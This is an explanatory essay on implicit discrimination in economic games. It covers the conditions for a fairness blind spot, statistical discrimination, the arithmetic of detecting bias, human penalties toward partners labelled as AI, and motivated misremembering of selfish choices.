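# Why people endorse equal treatment yet discriminate without noticing

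## What it means to discriminate without noticing

People discriminate without noticing when they treat groups unequally but believe they treat everyone alike. Economists sometimes call this implicit discrimination and psychologists more often call it unconscious bias, though the terms do not cover exactly the same cases. Much of the evidence comes from economic games, experiments in which choices under fixed rules determine how much money the players receive. Because a game records what each player did with the money, researchers can compare that with what the player says about it.

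In a hypothetical experiment, a player receives 10 units of money in each of twenty rounds and decides how much to pass to a new partner each time. Ten of the partners belong to her own group and ten to another, and she can see no other difference between them. On average, she passes 3.1 units to partners from her own group and 2.5 to partners from the other. When the experimenter asks her later, she says that people should get the same whichever group they belong to, and that group made no difference to what she gave.

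Perhaps she does not know her own mind. But she may also be lying, or the 0.6 units may be luck. Her case is a fairness blind spot only if four things are true:

1. She endorses a fairness principle (a rule about how to treat people), here that group membership should make no difference.
2. She treats the two groups differently.
3. Group membership causes the difference.
4. She sincerely believes that she kept to the principle.

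Drop any one of these and the case becomes something more ordinary.

### Endorsing the principle

People who openly prefer one group know that they do, but they seem to be rare, at least when they choose between groups in plain view. In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) collected more than 60,000 anonymous decisions from 3,537 UK adults about which workers should get a £2 bonus for a copying task. Each decision involved a pool of workers split equally between two groups, such as men and women. Participants picked six workers, either by setting the number from each group or by asking for a random draw. When the two groups had done the same amount of work on average and the choice did not affect the participant's own pay, 89% to 95% split the bonuses evenly or left them to chance, with the lowest figure for LGBTQ+ status and the highest for ethnicity. The share who favoured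 a particular group ran from 2% (for men) to 6% (for non-LGBTQ+ workers). Even when participants could earn money by favouring one group, 75% turned it down.

That is good evidence that the principle is common, but weaker evidence that people live by it. Anyone who picks four men and two women can see the imbalance. The player with twenty partners met them one at a time, so she never had to compare 3.1 with 2.5.

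A person may also hold a fairness principle that does not apply to both parties. This matters most in experiments with an AI label, which identifies a player's partner as an AI system, whether or not it is one. A player who passes 3 units to a human and 1 unit to a partner with an AI label may think that software has no use for money and no claim to it. Whether or not that view is right, a player who holds it has not broken their own rule. A researcher can call this a blind spot only if the player agrees that humans and AI partners should get the same. A general statement that everyone deserves equal treatment is not enough, because the player may not count a machine as part of "everyone".

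Treating groups equally is also different from splitting equally with oneself. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) expresses a player's preferences as

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

where x is the player's own payoff, xᵢ the payoff of a member of the player's group and xₒ the payoff of an outsider. The weights α and γ say how much the player cares about each. A player with γ below α favours the in-group, and a player with γ equal to α is a "universalist". Someone with both weights at zero keeps all the money every time, which is selfish but does not discriminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* notes that philosophers might dispute whether 50/50 is the fair division in these games anyway. A test of equal treatment can avoid that dispute by comparing what two partners get, and ignoring how far either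 falls short of half.

### Different treatment, with the group as its cause

Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, define discrimination as treating members of a minority less favourably than otherwise identical members of a majority in similar circumstances. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) likewise defines it as disadvantageous treatment that stems in some respect from the properties distinguishing the groups, and leaves open whether the term is purely descriptive or also implies that the treatment is wrong. The descriptive sense is enough for a question about self-knowledge, since the player can be mistaken about whether she gave some people less because of their group membership, even if she wronged nobody.

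Both definitions concern how people act. A person may feel cold towards a group, or score high on an implicit measure (a test that infers an attitude from speed or errors in a task), and still treat everyone the same.

The partner's group must also be the cause of the difference. Suppose that the ten partners from the other group all came in the second half of the session, when the player had grown tired of giving. Her averages could differ by 0.6 even if the group had no effect. Studies of wages have the same problem. Bertrand and Duflo point out that a statistical comparison can show a gap by race or gender even when the employer used neither, because the employer saw something about the workers that the researcher did not. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the group at random. In a correspondence study, for example, they send fictitious applications to real employers and randomly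 choose which name, and so which apparent race, goes on each application.

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) define discrimination on a single application as responding differently to a distinctively white name than to a distinctively Black name on the same application. Nobody can observe both responses, since each application goes out under one name. Kline and Walters therefore define systematic discrimination as a difference between an employer's underlying probabilities of calling back white and Black applicants. A small sample of applications may show no trace of this difference.

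The player is in much the same position when she judges herself. If she says the group made no difference, she is claiming that she would have given the same amount had her partner belonged to the other group, but she never made that choice. She has to rely on introspection about why she acted, or on any pattern she can see in her past choices.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists traditionally give two reasons why people discriminate. One is taste, a liking or dislike for a group. The other is statistical discrimination, in which people treat others differently because of beliefs about their group's average behaviour, and no liking or dislike need come into it. An employer who has only a rough test score for each applicant might estimate ability as

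estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the test. With w at 0.5, an applicant who scores 70 and comes from a group that averages 60 gets an estimate of 65. An applicant with the same score from a group that averages 50 gets an estimate of 60 and loses the job. If the test carries no information at all, w falls to 0 and the employer judges by group alone.

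There is a serious case for allowing statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by their group's average. Bertrand and Duflo say that it is efficient in theory, treats people with the same expected productivity alike, and involves no animus. But it disadvantages people who are better than their group's average and cannot show it. Many people discriminate this way even when they gain nothing from it. Gagnon and Nosenzo studied decisions in which one group had done more work on average and participants earned the same whatever they chose. They found that 39% (for LGBTQ+ status) to 58% (for gender) gave that group more of the bonuses. Participants could see that the two groups overlapped, so they knew that some of the money might go to less productive workers. Between 37% and 50% still treated the groups equally.

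A person who engages in statistical discrimination and would readily say so does not have a fairness blind spot. Either they never believed that the group should make no difference, or they know that they made an exception. The blind spot can arise when a person doesn't notice that they are discriminating statistically. A player could expect less of one group, act on that expectation, and honestly report that she judged each partner individually. Bertrand and Duflo doubt that taste-based and statistical discrimination can be sharply separated. An employer who feels distant from a group may never bother to learn much about its members, and then treat them all as unknown quantities.

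### Sincere denial

Sincerity is the hardest of the conditions to check. A player who knows she favoured her own group may deny it to look good. Moral hypocrisy, a related case, means wanting to appear fair, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifice that being fair requires. A player who says she has no idea whether the group mattered is not blind in the relevant sense either, because she does not believe she kept to her principle.

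Economists' standard models, based on taste and statistics, treat discrimination as conscious. In *Implicit Discrimination*, Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan (2005) proposed adding discrimination that is unintentional and outside the discriminator's awareness. They expected to find it where people pay little attention, work under time pressure, or face an ambiguous choice that could have several innocent explanations. Their own early test provided only weak evidence. They asked 115 people to each pick the best 15 of 50 résumés, which had randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding first names, and found no discrimination on average. Only the participants who said afterwards that they had felt rushed picked disproportionately few résumés with African-American names.

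*Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (2022) distinguishes being unaware of one's own mental associations from failing to realise how they affect one's behaviour, and uses the term "unconscious bias" only for the second. A fairness blind spot requires only this second kind of unawareness. The player may know that she feels warmer towards her own group and still be sure that the feeling did not affect how she divided the money.

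### The rules of four games

In-group favouritism, which is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, can come from caring more about insiders or from expecting them to behave better. How much an unequal payment reveals about the cause depends on the game. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, sort the common games by how well they separate the two causes.

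The invented player was playing the **dictator game**, in which one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In a 2011 meta-analysis, dictators gave about 28% of the sum on average. Because the partner cannot respond, the dictator has no need to predict what the partner will do. Everett and colleagues therefore read behaviour in this game as mainly a matter of preferences. Beliefs about what the partner is like may still matter, since a dictator might give less to people she thinks are rich or undeserving.

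The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. The proposer offers a way to divide a sum, such as $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. If the responder accepts, they each get those amounts, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A proposer who offers outsiders more could be generous to them or could expect them to reject low offers. A responder who rejects $2 from an outsider but accepts it from an insider is easier to interpret, because the responder doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction. Proposers also care about appearances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan in which the responders did not know the size of the sum. The average offer out of $10 was $3.54. It fell to $2.61 when proposers could label their offers "this is fair", and rose to $4.67 when an independent third party would judge the offers'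 fairness. People who adjust their offers to an audience may also adjust their answers to a questionnaire.

In the **trust game**, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. For example, an investor with 10 units sends 5, which the experimenter triples to 15. If the trustee returns 7, the investor ends with 12 and the trustee with 8. If the trustee returns nothing, they end with 5 and 15. Sending less to one group may therefore be statistical discrimination, a guess that its members will not pay the money back. The trustee doesn't have to make such a guess, and Everett and colleagues treat the trustee's choice as driven mostly by preferences.

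In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they might get 3 units each, and if both defect, 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if both defect than if both cooperate. A player who cooperates only with her own group may care more about its members, or may think that only they will cooperate in return. A researcher cannot tell which from her choices alone.

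### How a bias can escape its owner

Someone can break a rule over twenty choices and miss it partly because people rarely get to compare how different groups are treated. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but does not know how the same official treats everybody else. Even when all the facts are available, their layout affects whether people notice discrimination. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), subjects read about the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of a fictitious company. They easily spotted the unfairness when the better-qualified gender earned less within a department, but found it harder to spot when the underpayment did not leave the better-qualified gender earning less.

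The rest of the explanation is arithmetic. The player's gifts vary for reasons unconnected with groups, such as her mood or a wish to round off. Let this ordinary variation have a standard deviation of 1 unit per choice, and let 0.6 units be her true gap, the one that would emerge if she played for ever. The standard error says how far the gap in a single session will typically stray from the true one. With ten partners in each group it is

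√(1²/10 + 1²/10) ≈ 0.45 units.

So a gap of 0.6 is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually want about 2. A player with this bias would reach that standard in roughly 27% of sessions. In about 9%, her averages would be equal or favour the other group. She would need about 44 partners from each group for an 80% chance of reaching the standard.

Signal detection theory, which Jakob and colleagues apply to judgements about other people's discrimination, measures how well an observer can tell signal from noise by d′, the distance between the two distributions divided by their common spread. Here the noise is the gap that an unbiased player shows by luck, the signal is the gap that this player shows, and d′ is 0.6/0.45, or about 1.3. Suppose half the players have the bias, and a bookkeeper has a perfect record of every session, while the player has only her memory of twenty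 small decisions. The bookkeeper's best rule is to call any gap above 0.3 a bias, and it would still give the wrong answer about one time in four.

She might still know by other means. *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses the philosopher Jules Holroyd's distinction between observational awareness, in which people infer an attitude from their behaviour, and introspective awareness, in which they are acquainted with it more directly. People can't reliably infer an attitude from behaviour this noisy, but experiments are needed to find out whether introspection works any better.

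Now suppose 1,000 players with the same true gap play the same game. Averaging over them divides the standard error by the square root of 1,000, to about 0.014 units. The gap of 0.6 is then more than 40 standard errors from zero, too large to attribute to luck. The bias is clear in the group, even though most of the players could check their own records and reasonably find no sign of it.

The average does not show which players are biased, however. A mean gap of 0.6 would also appear if 300 players had a gap of 2 units and the other 700 had none. If all 1,000 then said that the group had made no difference, 700 of them would be right, and a researcher who inferred 1,000 fairness blind spots from the average and the denials would be wrong about those 700. The spread of the individual gaps can help distinguish the two cases, since their standard deviation would be about 0.45 if everyone shared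 the same bias and about 1 in the mixed case.

In real populations, some people and employers seem to discriminate much more than others. In *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2018) had 141 people divide money with insiders and outsiders under several conditions. The average participant favoured insiders, but 34% showed the same preferences towards both groups in every condition, so, as the paper puts it, "the average is not representative". In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) found that hiring discrimination was slight at most jobs and heavy at a few. They estimated that 17% of employers discriminate by race. They calculated that even with ten applications to each job, an investigator who wanted to falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the employers who don't discriminate would catch only 7% to 10% of those who do.

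Knowing how common discrimination is among employers can help a researcher interpret one employer's callbacks. Suppose an employer receives two white and two Black applications and calls back only the two white applicants. If the employer chose two applicants and race played no part in the choice, this would still happen one time in six, so it is weak evidence by itself. Yet in an experiment with applications from recent graduates, Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern involved discrimination. That estimate depends on how common discrimination was among the jobs in the experiment, and the same callbacks would be weaker evidence where it was rare.

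## Economic games: how people treat different groups and partners labelled as AI

On average, people in economic games treat members of their own group somewhat better than outsiders. A 2014 meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation found a difference of d = 0.32, a small to medium effect. Here d is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of individual choices. If choices towards insiders and outsiders each follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen choice towards an insider will be more cooperative than one towards an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

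*Discrimination in the laboratory* (Lane, 2016) examined 441 results from 77 studies in economics and found significant discrimination between groups in roughly a third. People may also have discriminated in some of the other two-thirds, because small experiments often miss real differences. If the true gap were 0.32 standard deviations everywhere, an experiment with 50 people facing insiders and 50 facing outsiders would detect it only a little over a third of the time. Lane's count could therefore come from mild favouritism almost everywhere, or from strong favouritism in some settings and none in others.

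Lane also found more discrimination between groups created in the laboratory than between ethnic groups or nationalities, and the most between socially or geographically distinct groups. In experiments on gender, people tended to favour the opposite sex over their own. There was evidence that both taste and beliefs about outsiders contribute to discrimination against them, but taste explained the general pattern better.

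Psychologists use the term "minimal groups" for laboratory groups based on something trivial, such as a preference for Klee's paintings over Kandinsky's or a coin toss. People may favour a fellow admirer of Klee more readily than someone of their own ethnicity, possibly because most have learned not to discriminate by ethnicity and take some care over it, while nobody has told them to be fair to admirers of Kandinsky. If so, much of the favouritism in minimal groups may break no principle that the players hold. But people do not always take such care with real groups. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, found that people cooperate more with their compatriots than with foreigners.

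### Race in the ultimatum game

Discrimination can also cost the person who discriminates money. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Cost of Racial Bias in Economic Decisions* describes an ultimatum game that Jennifer Kubota and Elizabeth Phelps ran with 49 participants of various ethnic and racial backgrounds. Participants could accept or reject offers to split $10. The proposers were virtual, so the researchers controlled both the offers and the proposers' apparent race.

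Participants accepted more offers from white proposers than from Black ones, and Black proposers had to offer more to get a deal. Participants who rejected an offer from a Black proposer that they would have accepted from a white one gave up their own share of the money. The sums were small, however, and the researchers note that people might be less willing to reject offers because of race if they had more to lose.

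The participants treated proposers who were neither white nor Black much as they treated white ones. A general preference for one's own race would not easily explain this, and Kubota and Phelps attributed the result to stereotypes or prejudices about Black Americans in particular.

They also suggest that people perceive the same offer as more or less fair depending on the proposer's race. This could easily create a fairness blind spot. A responder could follow the rule "reject unfair offers, whoever makes them" and see no inconsistency in her choices, because race had already influenced which offers looked unfair to her. But we can't tell from the rejections whether this happened, because a responder who knew she disliked Black proposers could have rejected the same offers.

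### Looking up a partner's group

People can discriminate by group only if they have some clue to which group a partner belongs to. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, recorded whether people looked for that information. They recruited 1,850 participants online and sorted them into minimal groups with a colour-identification task. Each participant then competed against an outsider for a bonus, which was meant to make the groups feel more important.

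In the main task, participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points with a partner. The selfish option gave them the most points. The generous option gave them slightly fewer, but the partner gained more than the participant gave up. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the partner was an insider. At that ratio, a participant who was generous to 20% of outsiders would be generous to 53% of insiders. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in every country they studied, though the amount varied considerably. It was greater in countries with less effective governments, as they had predicted, and also in more individualistic countries, where they had expected less.

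The screen showed the partner's group as a 1 or a 0 in small type, near a meaningless random number, and participants' webcams tracked their gaze. In 53% of trials, participants never looked at the group. They looked at the random number in 33% of trials, so some of their glances at the group may also have been idle. Webcams can miss quick glances, but if a participant really did not look, the group could not have influenced that choice, and all of the favouritism must have come from the trials in which participants did look.

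People who cared more about others' payoffs looked up the group more often, and on the whole they also discriminated more. Kind people have more opportunity to favour their own group, since someone who always takes the selfish option has no generosity to withhold from outsiders.

At the end of the session, participants divided 100 points in one more dictator game. The researchers first asked whether they wanted to know the other player's team, and 55% said yes. Whatever they answered, the computer then randomly showed them an insider, an outsider or a player whose team remained unknown, so some people who had preferred not to know found out anyway.

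Participants who had wanted to know gave outsiders about 10% less than insiders. When those who had preferred not to know found out, their estimated gap was in the same direction, but it was about a third as large and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A small bias in this group is still quite possible, but the gap differed significantly between the two groups of participants (p = 0.02).

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup suggest that a minority who want to know their partner's group may be responsible for the overall discrimination. "Minority" is hard to reconcile with their finding that 55% of participants asked for this information, although it fits the eye-tracking data, in which participants looked at the group in fewer than half of the trials. It is unclear why the other 45% declined. Some may have wanted to avoid temptation, and others may not have cared. Curiosity might explain some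 of the requests. Still, someone who asks for the other player's team just before dividing the money, and then gives outsiders less, seems unlikely to be discriminating without noticing.

### Whether most people discriminate or only some

Conclusions about blind spots depend a good deal on how discrimination is spread across people. In *Is Discrimination Widespread?*, Campbell and Brauer contrast a dispersed account, in which most people discriminate slightly and often without realising it, with a concentrated account, in which a minority do most of the discriminating. They favour the concentrated account, based on surveys and field experiments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the surveys, students from marginalised groups reported that around 20% of their peers discriminated, subtly or openly.

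In one field experiment, a Black or white actor walked behind a student towards the door of a campus building, while an observer recorded whether the student held the door. Of the 480 students, 87% of those followed by a white actor held it, compared with 82% of those followed by a Black actor. The difference was not statistically significant. Campbell and Brauer take this to suggest that 95% of students ignore race and 5% hold the door only for white people.

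They acknowledge in a footnote that 5% is only a net difference. Each student met only one actor, so it may be that 25% would hold the door only for a white person and 20% only for a Black person. A further difficulty concerns the dispersed account directly. If every student held the door 87% of the time for a white person and 82% of the time for a Black person, all of them would discriminate slightly. With one observation per student, this can't be distinguished from a case where 5% of students always discriminated and the rest never did, because the totals would be the same.

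Campbell and Brauer dealt with part of this problem by sending two applications to each of 66 people hiring for student jobs on campus, one with a white-sounding name and the other with an Arab- or Black-sounding name. Five of the 66 replied only to the white-sounding applicant, and none replied only to the other. This rules out large numbers of employers with opposite biases cancelling each other out, but most employers could still be slightly biased, since an employer who is a little less likely to answer one kind of applicant will usually answer both or neither.

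Campbell and Brauer's summary that between 5% and 20% of participants treated marginalised people worse also needs some care, because the 20% figure comes from an experiment in which passengers favoured the Asian actor over the white one. The actor dropped a stack of cards in a lift, and at least one passenger helped in 82% of the trials with an Asian actor and 62% of those with a white actor. In another version, passengers helped a woman without a hijab in 74% of trials and a woman wearing one in 56%, a difference that was close to statistically significant. When Campbell and Brauer combined the experiments that involved Black or Muslim people, they found a small but statistically significant disadvantage for these groups. The odds of better treatment were about 1.4 times as high for the white or non-Muslim person.

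Games are more useful here because researchers can observe many choices by the same person. Kranton and colleagues had each participant make 78 choices in minimal groups, formed from preferences for poems and pictures, and another 78 in political groups. They sorted people into types based on these choices, such as those who kept as much as they could and those who disliked unequal payments, and then checked whether a person's type changed when the partner was from outside their group.

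In the minimal groups, 61% of the 141 participants kept the same type towards insiders and outsiders. The share fell to 40% when the political groups were included, and to the 34% mentioned earlier when Kranton and colleagues also required the same type in a round without any groups. Sorting people by type might miss a small bias, because a person can give outsiders slightly less without changing type, so the researchers also checked the amounts of money. Nearly all of the people they had called "not groupy" showed favouritism close to zero in the minimal groups and only a little in the political groups.

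At the other extreme, 20% of the participants gave up some of their own income to make an outsider poorer. In the round without groups, only 5% of participants behaved as if they wanted to come out ahead of the other person, but 16% did so towards outsiders in the minimal groups and 21% towards political opponents.

The tendency also seemed to depend more on the person than on the particular group. Kranton and colleagues compared Democrats with independents who leaned Democratic and held the same political opinions. The Democrats favoured insiders even when the groups were based on poems and pictures, whereas the independents did not. *Deconstructing bias in social preferences reveals groupy and not-groupy behavior* (Kranton, Pease and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the work, reaches the same conclusion and reports that strongly "not groupy" people also decided faster, perhaps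 because they did not consider group membership. In the earlier version, among people who were keeping as much as they could from a political opponent, "not groupy" people averaged 1.7 seconds per choice and the others 2.3.

The sample was small and mostly students, so the percentages may not carry over to other populations. The variation among participants is harder to dismiss, because it appears in repeated choices by the same people. About a third of them could truthfully have said that the group made no difference to them, while the 20% who paid to reduce an outsider's income would have found that difficult to say honestly. Blind spots seem most likely among the people in between, whose choices shift when they meet an outsider, but not dramatically enough for them to notice.

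### A lower price for partners with an AI label

Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly run the same kinds of game with partners who are, or appear to be, AI systems. People tend to be less generous and cooperative towards an AI partner than towards a human one. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested how much of this difference an AI label alone can produce. They analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was human. Players did not know which label the others saw for them.

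In each of ten rounds, the players had 12 points to divide. They made proposals by moving around a triangular grid in which each cell stood for one division. Two players could end the round by staying on the same cell for ten seconds. The third player could join them there, but otherwise got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so everybody had a reason to agree quickly. One randomly drawn round determined the player's bonus.

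In groups with both labels, players labelled Human earned an average of 88 pence per round and players labelled AI earned 73 pence, about 18% less. The standardised gap (d = 0.44) is somewhat larger than the average gap between human insiders and outsiders, though the comparison is only rough because the two figures measure different kinds of behaviour.

A player's average earnings are the chance of being in the agreement multiplied by the average payment when in it. For the two labels this gives

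H: 0.882 × £0.996 ≈ £0.88

AI: 0.835 × £0.873 ≈ £0.73

Worse terms account for about 71% of the gap and exclusion for the other 29%. Players with an AI label were usually included in the deal but received a smaller share. Even when all three players agreed on a division, those with a Human label earned about 12 pence more. Godazgar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, who used the same bargaining structure to study gender. Women in that experiment earned less than men mostly because the other players left them out.

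Opening proposals show more clearly than final agreements how each individual treated the others, because an agreement depends on several people. Among players who faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, those labelled Human themselves offered an average of 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Those labelled AI offered 3.23 and 2.58. The similarity is unsurprising, since both groups were people who did not know they had a label. The pooled gap in opening offers showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds, even though the partners stayed the same.

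These players had a much better chance of noticing the difference than the invented player with her twenty partners. They saw both labelled opponents on the screen at once and set an amount for each in a single proposal. A player who repeatedly proposed 4 points for the human and 2 for the AI would almost certainly have noticed the gap. Participants in Gagnon and Nosenzo's experiment also compared groups directly, but they mostly treated them equally. One possible explanation is that many people do not apply the rule of equal treatment to AI. But the two experiments differ in other ways too. Gagnon and Nosenzo's participants were giving away bonuses, while these players were bargaining for their own money.

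A bargainer may offer less to an AI because she thinks it has a weaker claim to the money. She may also expect it to accept less, which would be statistical discrimination. Or she may expect it to bargain so hard that a deal with the human looks easier, and so focus her offer on the human. Godazgar and colleagues leave open which reason applies. Players kept an average of 5.37 points in two-person deals with an AI and 5.26 in those with a human. The difference was not clearly distinguishable from chance, so there is little sign that players gained or lost by favouring humans. But these figures cover only the deals that players reached, so they don't show what the other partner would have accepted.

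Because the labels were assigned at random, there is good reason to think they caused the gap. However, only 2,234 of the 3,249 people who joined a group were in the analysis, and the researchers do not report whether dropout rates differed between the two labels. About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the "AI" opponents were really AI. These doubts probably made the measured gap smaller, since a player who doubts a label has less reason to act on it.

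### Situations in which the gap disappears

An AI label does not always reduce cooperation. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded normative equivalence in human-AI cooperation*, found that the group's behaviour, not a partner's label, predicted how much people cooperated. Players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not tell who had contributed what. They therefore had little opportunity to respond differently to the AI's contribution, and whatever they contributed also benefited the humans in the group.

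In the bargaining game, by contrast, every proposal had a separate number for each opponent, so treating them differently required no effort. The two results are compatible because a person might be willing to give an AI less and still contribute normally to a group that includes one. So a null result in a shared task is weak evidence that people would treat an AI equally when dealing with it directly.

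An AI's behaviour can matter as well as how players see it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Fair agents overcame the penalty, but selfish and altruistic ones did not. The result for altruistic agents suggests that fear of being cheated isn't the only reason people cooperate less with machines, since an unfailingly generous machine should have eased that fear. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) suggests another motive, concluding that humans are keen to exploit benevolent AI. An agent that gives without conditions is easy to exploit, while a fair agent may make people feel that they owe it something in return, or that they can't get away with giving less.

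Godazgar and colleagues also cite work in which people learned from repeated interaction to choose trustworthy AI partners over human ones. This suggests that some of the reluctance comes from beliefs about how AI will behave, and that experience can correct them. It is a little puzzling, then, that the gap in the bargaining game lasted for ten rounds, since the supposed AI players were people and presumably behaved like people. Perhaps low offers early on led those players to settle for less, which would have made the low offers look reasonable. Players may also not learn much about each other's character from ten short rounds of moving around a grid.

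How people treat artificial partners also varies with age and country. In the bargaining game, players under 30 offered 0.86 points more to a human than to a partner labelled as AI, while those aged 50 or over offered 0.47 points more. Godazgar and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but the difference survived a correction for multiple comparisons. They also note that responses to artificial partners differ between countries, so a penalty measured in an American online sample may not hold elsewhere.

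### When unequal treatment of an AI breaks the player's own rule

A player who deliberately gives an AI less because she thinks software has no claim to the money is following her own principles. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) describe a similar attitude in the title of *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. The player is following her principles even though the "AI" in the bargaining game was really a person who lost money, because the experimenters had misinformed her.

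Her defence is weaker when the AI acts for a person, because a low offer then takes money from someone who has a use for it. Godazgar and colleagues told about half of their groups that the AI players might be independent agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The penalty for an AI label was almost the same in both versions, although the researchers had expected delegation to reduce it. Players labelled Human earned 16 pence more than those labelled AI when the AI was independent, and 15 pence more when it acted for somebody.

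The data are not precise enough to show that delegation makes no difference to the penalty, even though the penalties look similar. The 95% confidence interval runs from a penalty 8 pence smaller under delegation to one 7 pence larger, so delegation might have cut it by about half. The researchers also formally tested whether any difference was too small to matter, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). They did establish that a substantial penalty remains when a person stands to lose the money.

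Godazgar and colleagues cite studies in which people bargained more favourably with an AI once they understood that a human would receive its earnings. But *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that fairness, trust and cooperation declined when a language model made the partner's decisions.

A decline like this does not by itself show a blind spot. Suppose a player gives an AI's owner less and says that equality mattered less to her in that case. She has described her own behaviour correctly, though an observer may think she treated the owner badly, and she may be inconsistent if she also believes that all humans deserve the same. To have a blind spot, she would have to agree that a person who uses an AI should get the same as anybody else, give that person less because of the AI, and believe that she had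 not. Even then, she could defend giving less if she thinks that people who let a machine bargain for them have chosen to accept whatever it gets.

Comparisons between two AI partners avoid many of these complications. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 participants play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and also given a gender label such as male or female. Participants exploited "female" AI partners, meaning they defected while expecting the partner to cooperate, more than they exploited humans labelled female. They also distrusted "male" AI partners more than they distrusted humans labelled male, defecting because they expected the partner to defect.

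A belief that machines are owed less can't justify treating a "female" machine differently from a "male" one, as both are machines. If a player says that gender makes no difference to how she treats a partner, but she exploits the "female" AI more often than the "male" one, her claim is false. It's less clear that she has broken a fairness principle, because she might reasonably hold that the principle protects women and men, and that a program with a female label is neither. She would then be wrong about what influenced her without being unfair by her own standards. To count this as a fairness blind spot, a researcher would need to know beforehand that she thinks the principle also applies to machines with gender labels.

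A researcher could find out whether players endorse equal treatment by asking them, before the game, what each kind of partner should receive. A dictator game would then be a better test than bargaining, because a low payment could not be a tactic. Even so, the payments would show only how a player treated her partners, not whether she knew she was treating them differently. In the bargaining experiment, players' answers about whether they had changed their strategy because of the labels averaged slightly above the middle of the scale, which is consistent with some players knowing and others not. If two players each propose 4 points for the human and 2 for the AI, one may think that software deserves less, while the other may sincerely believe that she treats every partner alike.

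## What players say afterwards in interviews and questionnaires

The simplest way to tell these two players apart is to ask them. To interpret their answers, a researcher needs to know three things about each player: the rule she endorses, what she gave to each kind of partner, and what she believes about her own choices. Nobody seems to have published a study that collects all three from people who play with partners from different groups. The closest study collects all three, but it is about selfishness rather than discrimination.

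Other researchers have collected only some of this evidence. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, Czarnik compared principles with behaviour. Participants in a 2005 laboratory experiment judged what division of income would be fair before they knew their own position, and later played a game in which they could redistribute income. Once their own money was at stake, the vast majority abandoned the fairness norm. They may have done so knowingly.

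### How people remember their own selfish choices

In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) also asked people what they remembered doing. In the second of their five experiments, participants in Zurich learned the rules of a dictator game and stated the largest share they thought the decider could acceptably keep. They then played five times, each time choosing what percentage to give to a new anonymous partner. Participants next took a numeracy test for about five minutes, after which the researchers unexpectedly asked them how much they had given on average. They earned a bonus if their answer was within 10% of the truth.

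Of the 234 participants in the analysis, 69 had given less than they had called fair. On average, these people remembered giving more than they had (d = 0.54). The other 165, who had kept to their own standard, showed no such bias, even those whose standard let them give very little. The pattern held in a larger online experiment in which every 1% of error reduced the bonus, though the effect was smaller (d = 0.30).

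Carlson and colleagues found no sign that people who gave more than their own standard required remembered giving less than they did. This counts against the idea that people who can't remember what they gave simply fill in what they think is fair. In another experiment, the researchers made participants enter exactly the same choices as earlier players had made freely. Among participants who fell short of their own standard, those who still felt somewhat responsible remembered the amounts too favourably (d = 0.50), while those who felt no responsibility remembered them without bias. The two groups may have differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result fits the idea that people misremember to protect their view of themselves.

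The share of people who misremembered how much they had given varied a good deal between experiments. In Zurich, 58 of the 69 people who had given too little misremembered, compared with 64 of 143 in the larger online experiment. About two-thirds of those 64 remembered giving more than they had, and the rest remembered giving less. If honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, only about 22 people, or 15% of the 143, misremembered because the error flattered them. The same calculation for Zurich gives about 26 people, or 38% of the 69.

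Some of those people may have known their true average and lied, claiming a higher one even though it meant giving up the bonus. Carlson and colleagues think this is unlikely because the choices were anonymous, and because a general wish to make a good impression had little or no relation to what people reported. The people who had broken their own standard were also less confident in their memories, which fits real uncertainty better than deliberate lying.

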